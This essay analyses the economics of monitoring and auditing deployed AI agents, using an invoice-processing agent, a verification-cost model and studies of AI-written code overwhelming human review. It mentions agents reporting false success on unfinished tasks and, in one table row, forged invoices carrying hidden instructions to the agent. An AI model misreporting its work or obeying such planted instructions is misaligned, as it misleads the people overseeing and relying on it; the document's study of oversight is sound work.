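# The economics of monitoring and auditing deployed AI agents when failures surface slowly

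## What is being paid for when an AI agent is monitored or audited?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as code, web browsers or payment systems. For example, an agent can find an address, write a letter and send it, while a chatbot can draft the letter for someone else to send. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work, and is often not the developer that built the agent's underlying model. Tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

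Someone has to oversee an agent's work, and that costs money, whether a person reviews the output, software watches the agent or an auditor goes through the records afterwards. Some failures show up fast. Srikumar and Nguyen describe an agent inside Meta that exposed user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A payment to the wrong supplier may sit in the books for a year or more, until the right supplier complains or an auditor happens to find it. The interval between a failure and its discovery is the time to surface. When this time is long, the deployer pays for oversight now and gets the benefit much later, if at all. Checking may also become the scarce input as the work gets cheaper.

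### An agent in the accounts department

Invoice processing is a convenient case because agents already do it. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent inside Business Central, the company's business-management software, that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices. The agent extracts the amounts, dates and line items from each invoice. It then looks for the supplier in the firm's list, by registration number, by similarity of name and address, or by an AI search of past transactions if exact matching fails. It suggests a ledger account for each line and creates a draft purchase invoice. If it cannot identify the supplier or classify a line, it stops and asks for help. A person must approve the draft before it becomes an invoice in the books, and must also approve any new supplier.

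Most of these steps can go wrong without an obvious sign. The agent may pick the wrong supplier because the names are similar, or book a repair as new equipment, and the draft will look like any other. A false success, in which an agent reports a run as completed although the task was not done, is the kind of failure most likely to surface late. Microsoft warns that supplier matches and account suggestions can be inaccurate, and tells users to review every draft. The company tested the agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios against human reviewers, but its FAQ gives no error rate.

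### Verification, monitoring, audit and authentication

Verification means determining whether a piece of work is what the deployer wanted. For example, a clerk verifies an invoice by comparing the supplier, amount and account in the agent's draft with the PDF, then approving or rejecting the draft. The clerk needs to know what the right answer looks like, and the check takes the same few minutes whether or not the invoice is sound.

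Monitoring is continuous observation of the agent's actions while it runs or soon after. Microsoft, for instance, runs automated quality checks on all the invoices its agent processes. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, describes a stricter kind, in which automated systems track the agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either halt it or call in a person. Such a monitor might stop an invoice agent that tries to create five new suppliers in ten minutes. It detects only signs of trouble and doesn't have to establish whether any of the suppliers is genuine. This makes it cheaper than a clerk, but it may miss an error made through ordinary steps.

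An audit is a periodic examination of past work and records, often by someone independent of the deployer. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an audit as an independent review of records and activities that assesses whether controls are adequate and whether people followed policy. Audits may be internal or external. For example, an accountant might take 200 of the invoices an agent handled last year and trace each one from PDF to payment, repeating the exercise every spring. By then the money has gone, but the accountant can see patterns across months that no single invoice reveals, and has no stake in the agent looking good.

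Authentication is a narrower service that proves which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. Microsoft's invoice agent has its own user identity in the accounting system, so the records attribute its entries to the agent rather than to the clerk who switched it on. Authentication does not show whether those entries are right, and a fully authenticated agent can still pay the wrong supplier. Monitors and auditors nevertheless depend on it, because an action that nobody can attribute is hard to trace to its cause.

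### The five items on the bill

Oversight costs arise in roughly this order: logging, automated detection, human review of alerts, investigation, and repair. A deployer that monitors its agents pays for the first three every month, even one without errors, because correct actions also set off alerts. It pays for investigation and repair only after someone finds a failure.

Logging is the first expense because later monitoring and auditing rely on it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists what a log typically holds: every model call, tool use, memory read or write, and decision branch, with links from each action to what caused it. For a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories, Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping and processing all of this becomes impractical, and that even a bank willing to pay would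 find the data scattered among companies that do not share it. They do not estimate the cost. Often the records do not exist at all. Partnership on AI found, in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, that the software frameworks firms use to build agents do not consistently generate the records that monitoring needs. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes an open standard for such records, covering the agent's reasoning, its operations and their context.

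How long to keep the log is a separate decision, and an awkward one when failures surface slowly. Microsoft stores the prompts and responses of its invoice agent for 20 days to help with support requests. Someone investigating an error eighteen months later would no longer have them, and would have to work from the firm's books and the agent's timeline of steps, if the firm still had it.

Automated detection means software that reads the log, either through fixed rules or with a second AI model. It adds to the computing bill, by over 20% in one case that Srikumar and Nguyen cite, and Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much again as the agent itself. (Srikumar is also among the report's authors, so the two warnings are not independent.)

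Human review begins when the software raises an alert. At the bank, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement about a client or a discriminatory one, which requires knowledge of banking. Cybersecurity teams have reviewed alerts for longer, and their experience is not encouraging. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

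Once a reviewer, a supplier or an auditor finds an error, the deployer has to work out how it happened and what else the same fault affected. If the agent paid the wrong supplier because it confused two names, every similar invoice since the confusion began is suspect, and the longer the error went unnoticed, the more invoices have to be reopened. Detailed logs are worth their cost at this stage. *AgentTrace* aims to attribute failures reliably from its records, but the savings for an accounts department remain to be shown.

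Repair covers recovering the money, correcting the ledger, perhaps refiling a tax return, and changing the agent so it doesn't repeat the mistake. Its cost depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. Partnership on AI grades the need for real-time detection by three properties: the stakes of the agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's affordances, which are the powers its design gives it, such as lasting memory or a free choice of tools. It classes financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible. Microsoft's agent does none of these because it only writes drafts. This design reduces spending on repair but increases spending on verification, since a person has to look at every draft.

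### What NIST found missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the most complete list of obstacles to such oversight. It draws on three workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. It uses "monitoring" to mean any kind of measurement after a system goes into operation, and sorts monitoring into six kinds. The right-hand column below adds an example of each from an accounts department.

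| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | For an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of invoices booked to the right supplier and account |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Invoices stuck in the queue |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How long clerks look at a draft before they approve it |
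| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Forged invoices with hidden instructions to the agent |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Correct treatment of sales tax |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream | Late payment across many small suppliers |

Slow failures make functionality monitoring especially hard. Measuring an agent's error rate requires knowing which of its outputs were wrong, and Rao and colleagues report that this "ground truth" is often late, costly or unavailable after deployment. If wrong invoices take eighteen months on average to come to light, the count of January's errors is still badly incomplete in the summer of the following year, when the deployer may already have replaced the agent. They also cite the overhead of tracking performance over long periods and the difficulty of assembling logs from systems spread over many machines.

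Participants repeatedly raised the cost of comprehensive monitoring and the difficulty of hiring people qualified to run it. The cost rises for long agent tasks, and rises again if a human has to take part. One participant remarked that customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they see the point of it. The report lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among its open questions.

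All this is evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how common each difficulty is or what it costs. It consists of anonymous remarks and excerpts from papers, sorted into themes, and includes no measurements of prices or error rates. The papers also date from no later than June 2025, before much of the present deployment of agents.

### A worked example with invented numbers

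Public figures of this kind are scarce, so the calculations below use an invented firm with invented numbers. Its email volume is well above the 100-a-day limit of Microsoft's product.

The firm's agent processes 100,000 invoices a month and gets 500 of them wrong while reporting them done. The firm can tell in advance that 10,000 of the invoices are high-risk, say because the supplier is new or the sum is large. These contain 300 of the errors, and the other 200 are scattered among the remaining 90,000 invoices. A human check costs $3 per invoice and catches 80% of errors. An uncaught error costs $400 and surfaces after 18 months on average.

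Without any checking, each month's work therefore leads to $200,000 of future losses. The agent makes 500 errors a month, and each takes an average of 18 months to surface, so the books eventually contain about 9,000 undiscovered errors, which will cost $3.6 million.

The base rate is how common failures are in the work being checked. It is 0.5% for the firm as a whole, 3% among the high-risk invoices and about 0.2% among the rest. The miss rate is the share of failures that a check lets through, here 20%, so a clerk who checked all the high-risk invoices would find 240 errors and miss 60. The false alarm rate is the share of sound actions that a check wrongly flags.

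The share of alerts worth reviewing depends on how common errors are as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose the firm adds an automated detector that also catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags only 1% of sound invoices. Among the high-risk invoices, it raises 240 true alerts and 97 false ones, so roughly seven alerts in ten are worth a reviewer's time. Among the others, the detector is just as accurate but errors are rarer. It raises 160 true alerts and 898 false ones there, so about 85% of the reviewer's effort goes to invoices with nothing wrong.

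### Who pays, and who decides

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision. If the agent underpays a small supplier, who then spends weeks chasing the money, the supplier bears part of the loss, and a firm that counts only its own losses will see less reason to check the agent's work.

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose conduct it cannot fully observe and whose interests differ from its own. In economics, the agent is usually a person or a company. A finance manager who earns a bonus on this year's savings may cut back on checking and leave before the errors surface, leaving the owners with the losses. A vendor may know more about how its product fails than the deployer who buys it. Rao and colleagues heard complaints about both kinds of problem, including unequal access to the data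 that monitoring needs and the lack of any incentive to report incidents.

Sometimes no one inside the firm is responsible for monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* summarises a 2026 survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff. In the survey, 38% said that their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it. The survey comes from Cisco, which has an interest in the finding because its Splunk business sells monitoring software.

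## Why might checking become scarcer as AI work gets cheaper?

When an input to production becomes cheap, firms use more of it, and its complements, the other inputs they need alongside it, become relatively scarce. Suppose that before the invented firm bought its agent, a clerk processed each invoice for $6 and a colleague checked it for $3, so checking made up a third of the cost. If the agent processes an invoice for 10 cents and every invoice still needs a $3 check, checking makes up 97% of the cost. The firm may also take in ten times as many invoices because processing them is so cheap. It would then need ten times as many checks, and the people able to do them could ask for higher pay.

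The effect is strong here because every invoice needs exactly one check. If the firm could get the same assurance by running the agent twice and comparing the results, cheap processing would replace some checks, and checkers might become less scarce.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) develop a formal model of this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. They argue that as doing the work becomes almost free, the human capacity to verify it becomes the limit on growth.

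### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

The model gives every task two costs. The first is what it costs to have an agent do it:

cost to automate = task entropy ÷ (compute × knowledge)

Task entropy is the number of things someone would have to measure to get a task right. It is low for reading the total off an invoice and high for choosing a business strategy. Knowledge is what is public plus what the firm holds privately, such as five years of past invoices with the clerks' corrections. Doubling either compute or knowledge halves the cost of automating any task.

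The other cost is what a person must spend to establish that the work is right:

cost to verify = wage × feedback latency ÷ experience

Feedback latency is how long it takes for the outcome to show whether the work was sound, which is close to what the previous section called time to surface. Experience is the skill the checker has built up by doing such work. It lowers the cost of checking because an experienced person can often foresee a result without waiting for it. But experienced people also charge more. If an auditor with twice the experience needs half the time but charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues think this could happen at the top of many professions, and call it a "verification cost disease".

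Their example of short latency is a compiler error. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reports a mistake in milliseconds. Their example of long latency is a venture capital investment, which may take years to succeed or fail. In the accounts department, the bank's system accepts or rejects the format of the agent's payment file within, say, two seconds, but a wrong choice of supplier surfaces after 18 months. Under the formula, at the same wage and experience, verifying the choice of supplier costs about 24 million times as much as verifying the file.

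### Why the wait counts as a cost

Checking a supplier takes a clerk a few minutes, so the factor of 24 million does not reflect time spent checking. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by counting the whole period during which an error may remain undetected and whoever approved the work is liable for it. On this view, a firm that pays an expert to approve an investment is paying mainly for the expert to remain liable for the result for years, and only a little for the hours of reading.

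This is partly right, as the invented firm shows. Its clerk checks 10,000 high-risk invoices a month and misses 60 errors that will each cost $400. If errors surfaced after one month, about 60 would be outstanding at any time, an exposure of $24,000. At 18 months, 1,080 are outstanding and the exposure is $432,000. Exposure therefore grows in proportion to latency, as in the formula.

If reserves or insurance against that exposure cost the firm 10% of it per year, the 18-month wait adds 36 cents to each $3 check, and a one-month wait would add 2 cents. Latency here adds a modest amount to the cost of the clerk's time and does not multiply it. The added cost would be much larger for rare, ruinous errors, which are closer to what Catalini and colleagues have in mind. But their formula has no separate term for active checking work, so latency has to represent both that work and the cost of waiting.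 Latency probably ranks tasks sensibly in many cases, but it is a poor guide to how much a given check will cost.

### Two thresholds and four zones

Whether a task goes to an agent depends on the costs of automating and verifying it. Automation saves money if it costs less than the human wage. Verification is affordable if it costs less than the verification budget, the most anyone will pay for assurance on that task. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that humans can afford to verify.

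The two thresholds divide work into four zones. The percentages below describe an imaginary mix of tasks in the accounts department.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Copying the amount and date from an invoice | 50% |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Predicting which new suppliers will still be reliable in three years | 20% |
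| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Counting delivered goods in the warehouse | 10% |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Building a long partnership with a main supplier | 20% |

Agents can do 70% of these tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify 60%, so the measurability gap is 10 percentage points. But 20% of the tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents can do the work and people cannot afford to verify it. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts tasks in the Human Artisan Zone, such as the warehouse counts, which people can verify but agents cannot do. If 20% of tasks were in that zone and 10% in the Pure Tacit Zone, the gap would be zero, but the Runaway Risk Zone would still hold 20%. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the Runaway Risk share directly. They still use the gap to represent the pressure that pulls agents away from what people intended because, they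 argue, the two measures converge once agents can do nearly everything.

The gap widens in the model because more compute makes more tasks cheap to automate but does not make more of them affordable to verify. In a simplified version that ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by difficulty, the share that is cheap to automate equals the wage times compute, up to a maximum of 1, so enough compute makes every task cheap to automate. The share that people can afford to verify rises with experience and the verification budget, and falls with wages and latency. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to decline as agents take over the junior work in which people learn to check, which would reduce the share people can afford to verify and widen the gap further.

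This forecast depends on institutions as much as technology. In the paper, training raises experience, better records shorten latency, and stricter liability raises the verification budget, and any of these would move tasks out of the Runaway Risk Zone. MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), makes the stronger claim that biology fixes the time a human needs to check work.

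### Unverified work as hidden loss

Agents can still do the tasks that nobody can afford to verify, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to let them, because much of the eventual loss falls on others. They call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality, since bad output looks like good output until the latency has passed. Its size is:

hidden loss = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × volume of agent work

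Alignment is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the agents do what people meant. The model subtracts the hidden loss from the resources available for investment, because agents that do the wrong thing still use up computing power and money.

For the invented firm, with invoices as the unit of work, the formula gives 500 bad invoices a month when nobody checks anything. If the clerk checks the 10,000 high-risk invoices, 90% of the work remains unverified and the formula gives 450. The firm's real figure would be 260, made up of 200 errors among the unchecked invoices and 60 that the clerk missed. The formula's figure is too high because it assumes errors are spread evenly, while the clerk checked the invoices most likely to be wrong. The formula also assumes that all checked invoices are correct, which leaves out the 60 missed errors but only partly offsets the overestimate.

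Catalini and colleagues write that this loss accumulates as hidden debt. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, quotes Catalini comparing it to technical debt that will one day "come due". But the equation deducts the loss as it occurs and keeps no running total of undiscovered errors. If the delay is added and nothing is checked, the invented firm's backlog levels off at the 9,000 errors already calculated, because old errors then surface as fast as new ones arise. The backlog keeps rising only if the volume, the error rate or the delay does. Catalini and colleagues predict rapid growth in volume, so they may well be right about the debt, but their argument depends on that growth. The firm would see trouble on a large scale only 18 months after the expansion began.

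Two earlier failures of automated systems are partial precedents, though neither involved AI agents of the present kind. Zillow Offers, a house-buying business, collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm overvalued homes, which fits the pattern of losses building up unseen. The 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading drained liquidity from US share markets within minutes, fits less well because the failure surfaced almost immediately.

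### How much of the scarcity is assumed

Catalini and colleagues present a theoretical model that takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth of compute as given. The core model contains no estimates of experience, latency or alignment from real firms. It assumes that latency raises the cost to verify, so the model is not evidence for that effect. Catalini and colleagues note that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. The model would predict this pattern, but we would also expect it if early systems simply did these tasks best.

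The mathematics also supports a weaker conclusion than the prose. Catalini and colleagues write that verification "strictly" caps the value agents create. In their equations, only verified agent work counts as productive, and it combines with human steering and verification as follows:

effective labour = verification^(1 − α) × execution^α

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of execution. If α is one half and agents do most of the execution, a hundredfold increase in verified agent work raises effective labour tenfold, even with no more human verification. Verification becomes scarcer in the sense that an extra hour of it is ten times as valuable. This scarcity slows growth but doesn't stop it.

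A true cap would require the cost of checking to depend on how much work is waiting to be checked, and the formula for the cost to verify includes no such dependence. The paper argues separately that human oversight cannot keep pace with the volume of agent work, which would push the verifiable share towards zero. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the model.

The choice of equation also affects verification's share of total pay. If each input earns what it adds, this form (known as Cobb-Douglas) keeps that share constant however cheap execution becomes. In the opening example, with one check for every invoice, the share rose from a third to 97%. If agents could readily substitute for checkers, it would fall. Catalini and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose the form for convenience, and that other forms would allow different degrees of complementarity. The whole argument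 therefore depends on how easily cheap execution can replace human checking, which is an open empirical question.

There is a further problem of definition. In the paper, any check that becomes measurable, such as a unit test (a small program that confirms whether a piece of code behaves as it should), immediately counts as execution. Verification is whatever remains. Suppose the invented firm buys software that matches each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note, and so halves its clerks' checking time. A manager would say that checking had become cheaper. Under the paper's definition, part of it has stopped being verification, and the rest is as scarce as before. The scarcity of verification is therefore partly true by definition, and no improvement in automated checks could refute it. (The authors do not hold to this throughout, as the compiler error serves as their example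 of cheap verification.)

They also consider using AI systems to check other AI systems, at a cost that falls with the price of compute. This would remove the bottleneck, but they assume that the checker and the agent share many of the same blind spots. Evidence could refute the claim if it were stated in terms of the total human hours spent checking each piece of accepted work, whatever those hours are called.

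### Judgment as the lasting complement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, agree that AI makes some human input more valuable, but they think that input is judgment. They model AI as a tool that a person uses to improve a piece of work in successive rounds. The tool replaces skill at implementation, such as calculating or drawing, but not opportunity judgment, the ability to notice that something could be better.

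In the basic model, a worker finds another improvement with probability g in each round and stops after failing to find one. If each improvement is worth M, net of effort, the whole process is worth M × g ÷ (1 − g). A worker who finds the next improvement half the time produces M, and one who finds it 90% of the time produces 9M. A tool that doubles M is therefore worth nine times as much to the more perceptive worker. In an accounts department, an employee who notices that the firm is paying three suppliers for the same service gains more from an agent than one who was merely quick at data entry.

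Agrawal and colleagues separately consider payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do once the facts are clear, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis. It complements the tool only if people do not cut their own effort too far in response. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) had already shown that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgment and lowers the returns to others, and that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would improve them. Agrawal and colleagues therefore do not claim that all judgment becomes more valuable. They do conclude that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because it requires someone to specify the judgment in advance and so gives up the human judgment that has become valuable.

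Catalini and colleagues reply that agents which plan, simulate and learn will acquire judgment too, so the human advantage will keep shrinking. Nobody can yet say how far this prediction will hold. They also reply that the volume of work limits checking. A manager who can recognise good work can judge the output of one agent, but she doesn't have time to judge the output of a hundred. This objection holds even if agents never acquire much judgment, although the formula for the cost to verify leaves out volume.

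For much work the two accounts overlap. An agent might learn from past corrections how to book a repair. But whether the firm should have repaired the machine or replaced it depends on plans that nobody may have written down, and checking the agent's recommendation takes the same judgment as making it. The accounts differ more on what firms will do. Agrawal and colleagues expect people to stay involved because their judgment becomes more valuable, while Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy agents without anyone exercising that judgment. Late failures support Catalini and colleagues' more worried view, because a firm learns how valuable the judgment was only after going without it. The basic model of Agrawal and colleagues does not include this delay.

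### Cheap checks, and checks that firms drop

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once it is written in a formal language, a program can check each step against the rules of logic, often in seconds. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification, and point out that it lets people rely on a result without understanding how the AI produced it. In accounting, software can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, that the invoice number is new, and that the bank account is the one on file. For tasks like these, checking can get cheaper along with the work.

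A test covers only what someone thought to put in it. Catalini and colleagues give the example of code that passes every functional test but still contains a hidden vulnerability. Likewise, an invoice can add up even though the goods never arrived. Writing a better test takes human judgment, but the firm pays for that judgment once and can then run the test on every invoice.

Each person who checks work by hand has to repeat the effort. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers. An author sets out an argument once, but every reviewer and reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. Similarly, the clerk, the outside accountant and the tax inspector may each have to reconstruct an agent's reasoning to check an invoice. Anything that makes the agent's work easier to follow, such as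 a note explaining why it chose a supplier, saves time for all of them. The paper does not measure these savings, but its argument is a useful correction to the idea that the effort needed to verify work is fixed by the task.

Better AI can also reduce the demand for checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to AI and how deeply to check its output. Shallow checks catch obvious errors with little effort, while deeper ones require recalculation or an expert. If a check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task. A small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker switch abruptly between not delegating, delegating with checks, and delegating without them.

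At an error rate of 3%, checking the invented firm's high-risk invoices costs $30,000 a month and prevents $96,000 of losses. If a better agent cut the error rate to 0.9%, checking would prevent only $28,800 of losses, less than the checks cost, so the firm would stop. Checking would then be less scarce, in the sense that the firm would no longer want it. The firm's monthly bill for checks and errors would fall from $54,000 to $36,000, but undiscovered errors would rise from 60 a month to 90, increasing the hidden loss by half.

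### Long tasks and the cost of trying again

Agents often fail at long tasks, and a person may have to review each attempt. Suppose a firm wants its agent to reconcile a year of supplier accounts, which would take a person 40 hours. A reviewer needs 8 hours to tell whether each result is right, and the firm discards failures and reruns the agent until one passes. If the agent succeeds half the time, the firm can expect two attempts and 16 hours of review. If it succeeds one time in ten, the firm can expect ten attempts and 80 hours of review, twice the labour of doing the job by hand. Even if computing is free, the agent saves labour only when its chance of success is greater than the review time per attempt divided by the time the job takes by hand, which here is 20%.

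Agents are less likely to succeed at longer tasks. A common measure of an agent's reliability is its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes in half of its attempts. The table shows the horizon an agent needs before it saves any labour on the 40-hour job, under two assumptions about the risk of failure. In the middle column, the agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour. In the right-hand column, the risk declines as the task goes on, so that the chance of success is 0.5 raised to the power (task length ÷ horizon)^0.7.

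| Review time as a share of the job | Horizon needed, constant risk | Horizon needed, declining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 20% | 17.2 hours | 12.0 hours |
| 30% | 23.0 hours | 18.2 hours |

Cheaper computing does not change any of these figures, and in that sense verification limits long tasks. But the limit is moving, because the measured length of software tasks that agents can complete has been doubling within months. An agent that requires more labour than it saves on this job one year may produce a net saving the next.

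The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer accepts a wrong reconciliation, the firm saves the cost of a retry, and the bill looks lower until the error surfaces. The calculation may also overstate costs, because the firm can correct a nearly right attempt, which may take an hour, instead of discarding it.

The firm can save the most review time by dividing the job. With a 12-hour horizon, reviewing the whole reconciliation takes about 81 hours under constant risk, or 40 under declining risk. If the firm splits it into five parts of 8 hours and a reviewer spends 1.6 hours checking each attempt at a part, the total drops to about 13 hours under either assumption, because a failure wastes only one part. This works for supplier accounts, which the reviewer can check one supplier at a time, but not for a six-month negotiation with a supplier, where nobody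 may know whether the opening offer was a mistake until the contract has run for a year.

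## Is checking already the bottleneck, and how much of it do firms buy?

Most field evidence on whether checking is scarce comes from software. Programmers adopted AI agents early, and their tools record who wrote each change, who approved it and when. Programmers usually change shared code through a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads and approves before it joins the main version. A pull request plays much the same role as the invoice agent's draft.

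### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, and subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months, a method called difference-in-differences. Developers started at different times, which helps to separate the effect of the tools from events that affected everyone, such as the officer's order.

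Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate is that a developer using AI tools at April's level produced 1.46 times as much as before. But reviewers face the total volume, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

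The company kept up mainly by changing who did the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI software | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

With 3.1 times the volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether reviewers who approved without comment read the code carefully or only glanced at it.

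After the order, AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The review times include hours when nobody was looking at the code, so they do not measure how much labour a review takes. The delay may not be general, since He and colleagues cite other studies in which agent-written pull requests merge faster, although reviewers accept fewer of them.

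The slowest careful reviews took longer in 2026 than before the surge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took about 63 hours or more from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was around 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours, then fell because more of them bypassed human review.

Careful human review was therefore scarce at this company, but it did not limit output. The previous section suggested measuring scarcity by the human hours spent checking each piece of accepted work. The study by He and colleagues did not measure hours, but the share of pull requests that received a review with comments fell by almost half. This fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that firms will use work they have not verified, although AI software looked at most of this code.

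The company's experience also suggests that AI work isn't always close to free. Its spending on Claude Code, its main coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Developers were producing more, but tool spending per pull request still rose more than tenfold, to about $19 by April, not counting the engineer's time.

### What happened to quality

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. At the new volume, that is about five times as many unmerged pull requests as before, and some of them will have taken up a reviewer's time.

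The share of pull requests that were reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues also found that in the week after an AI-authored pull request merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these authors seem to have been busier in general, without shifting their work toward repairs.

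He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they cannot rule out some harm. Their measures would miss most slow failures. The AI-authored share of pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so a lot of the AI-authored code had been in use for less than six months when the data ended. If its defects took as long to surface as the invented firm's wrong payments, hardly any would have appeared by then.

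He and colleagues also caution that developers chose when to adopt AI and that the size of the estimated effect varies with the statistical method. The company was keen on AI, put no limit on spending for the tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average. A company with a smaller surge might put less strain on its reviewers, though it might also have less automated review to relieve them.

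### More code, but few extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks. With all three generations of tools combined, commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30%.

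The table shows how the gain shrinks at each stage for two of the three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, and interactive agents write and edit code while the programmer watches. The middle column comes from a model discussed below.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
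| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern as a chain of human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review, coordination and design. How much of a gain passes through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas equation that Catalini and colleagues use, and 0 if the inputs must come in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues find that 0.25 fits best. If the previous stage multiplies its output by A while human effort stays the same, the next stage multiplies its own output by:

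(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by about 43%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 59%, because the first term vanishes and 0.25^(−1/3) is 1.59. Under Cobb-Douglas, output would have no such limit. This result is therefore some of the most direct evidence on how far cheap execution can replace human effort, which the previous section left open.

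But the estimate is a weak guide to the value of checking. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and the result suggestive. They fitted the model to autocomplete alone and assumed the same elasticity at every stage. When they applied it to interactive agents, it underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds, which they attribute to agents also helping with those later stages. The model also assumes that AI output is worthless until a person has reviewed it, but the company that He and colleagues studied merged close to a third of its pull requests without human review.

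The study also does not time any reviews, so the claim that review causes the losses is an inference. The largest losses in the table occur between lines of code and commits, usually before a colleague has seen the work. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that verbose code may explain part of that drop, and the programmer's own checking may explain another part. Formal review can explain only losses after a pull request exists, where the gain from interactive agents falls from 65% to 20%, but testing, coordination and decisions about when to publish also happen in that interval. A team that releases once a month may also put twice as many changes into each release without releasing more often.

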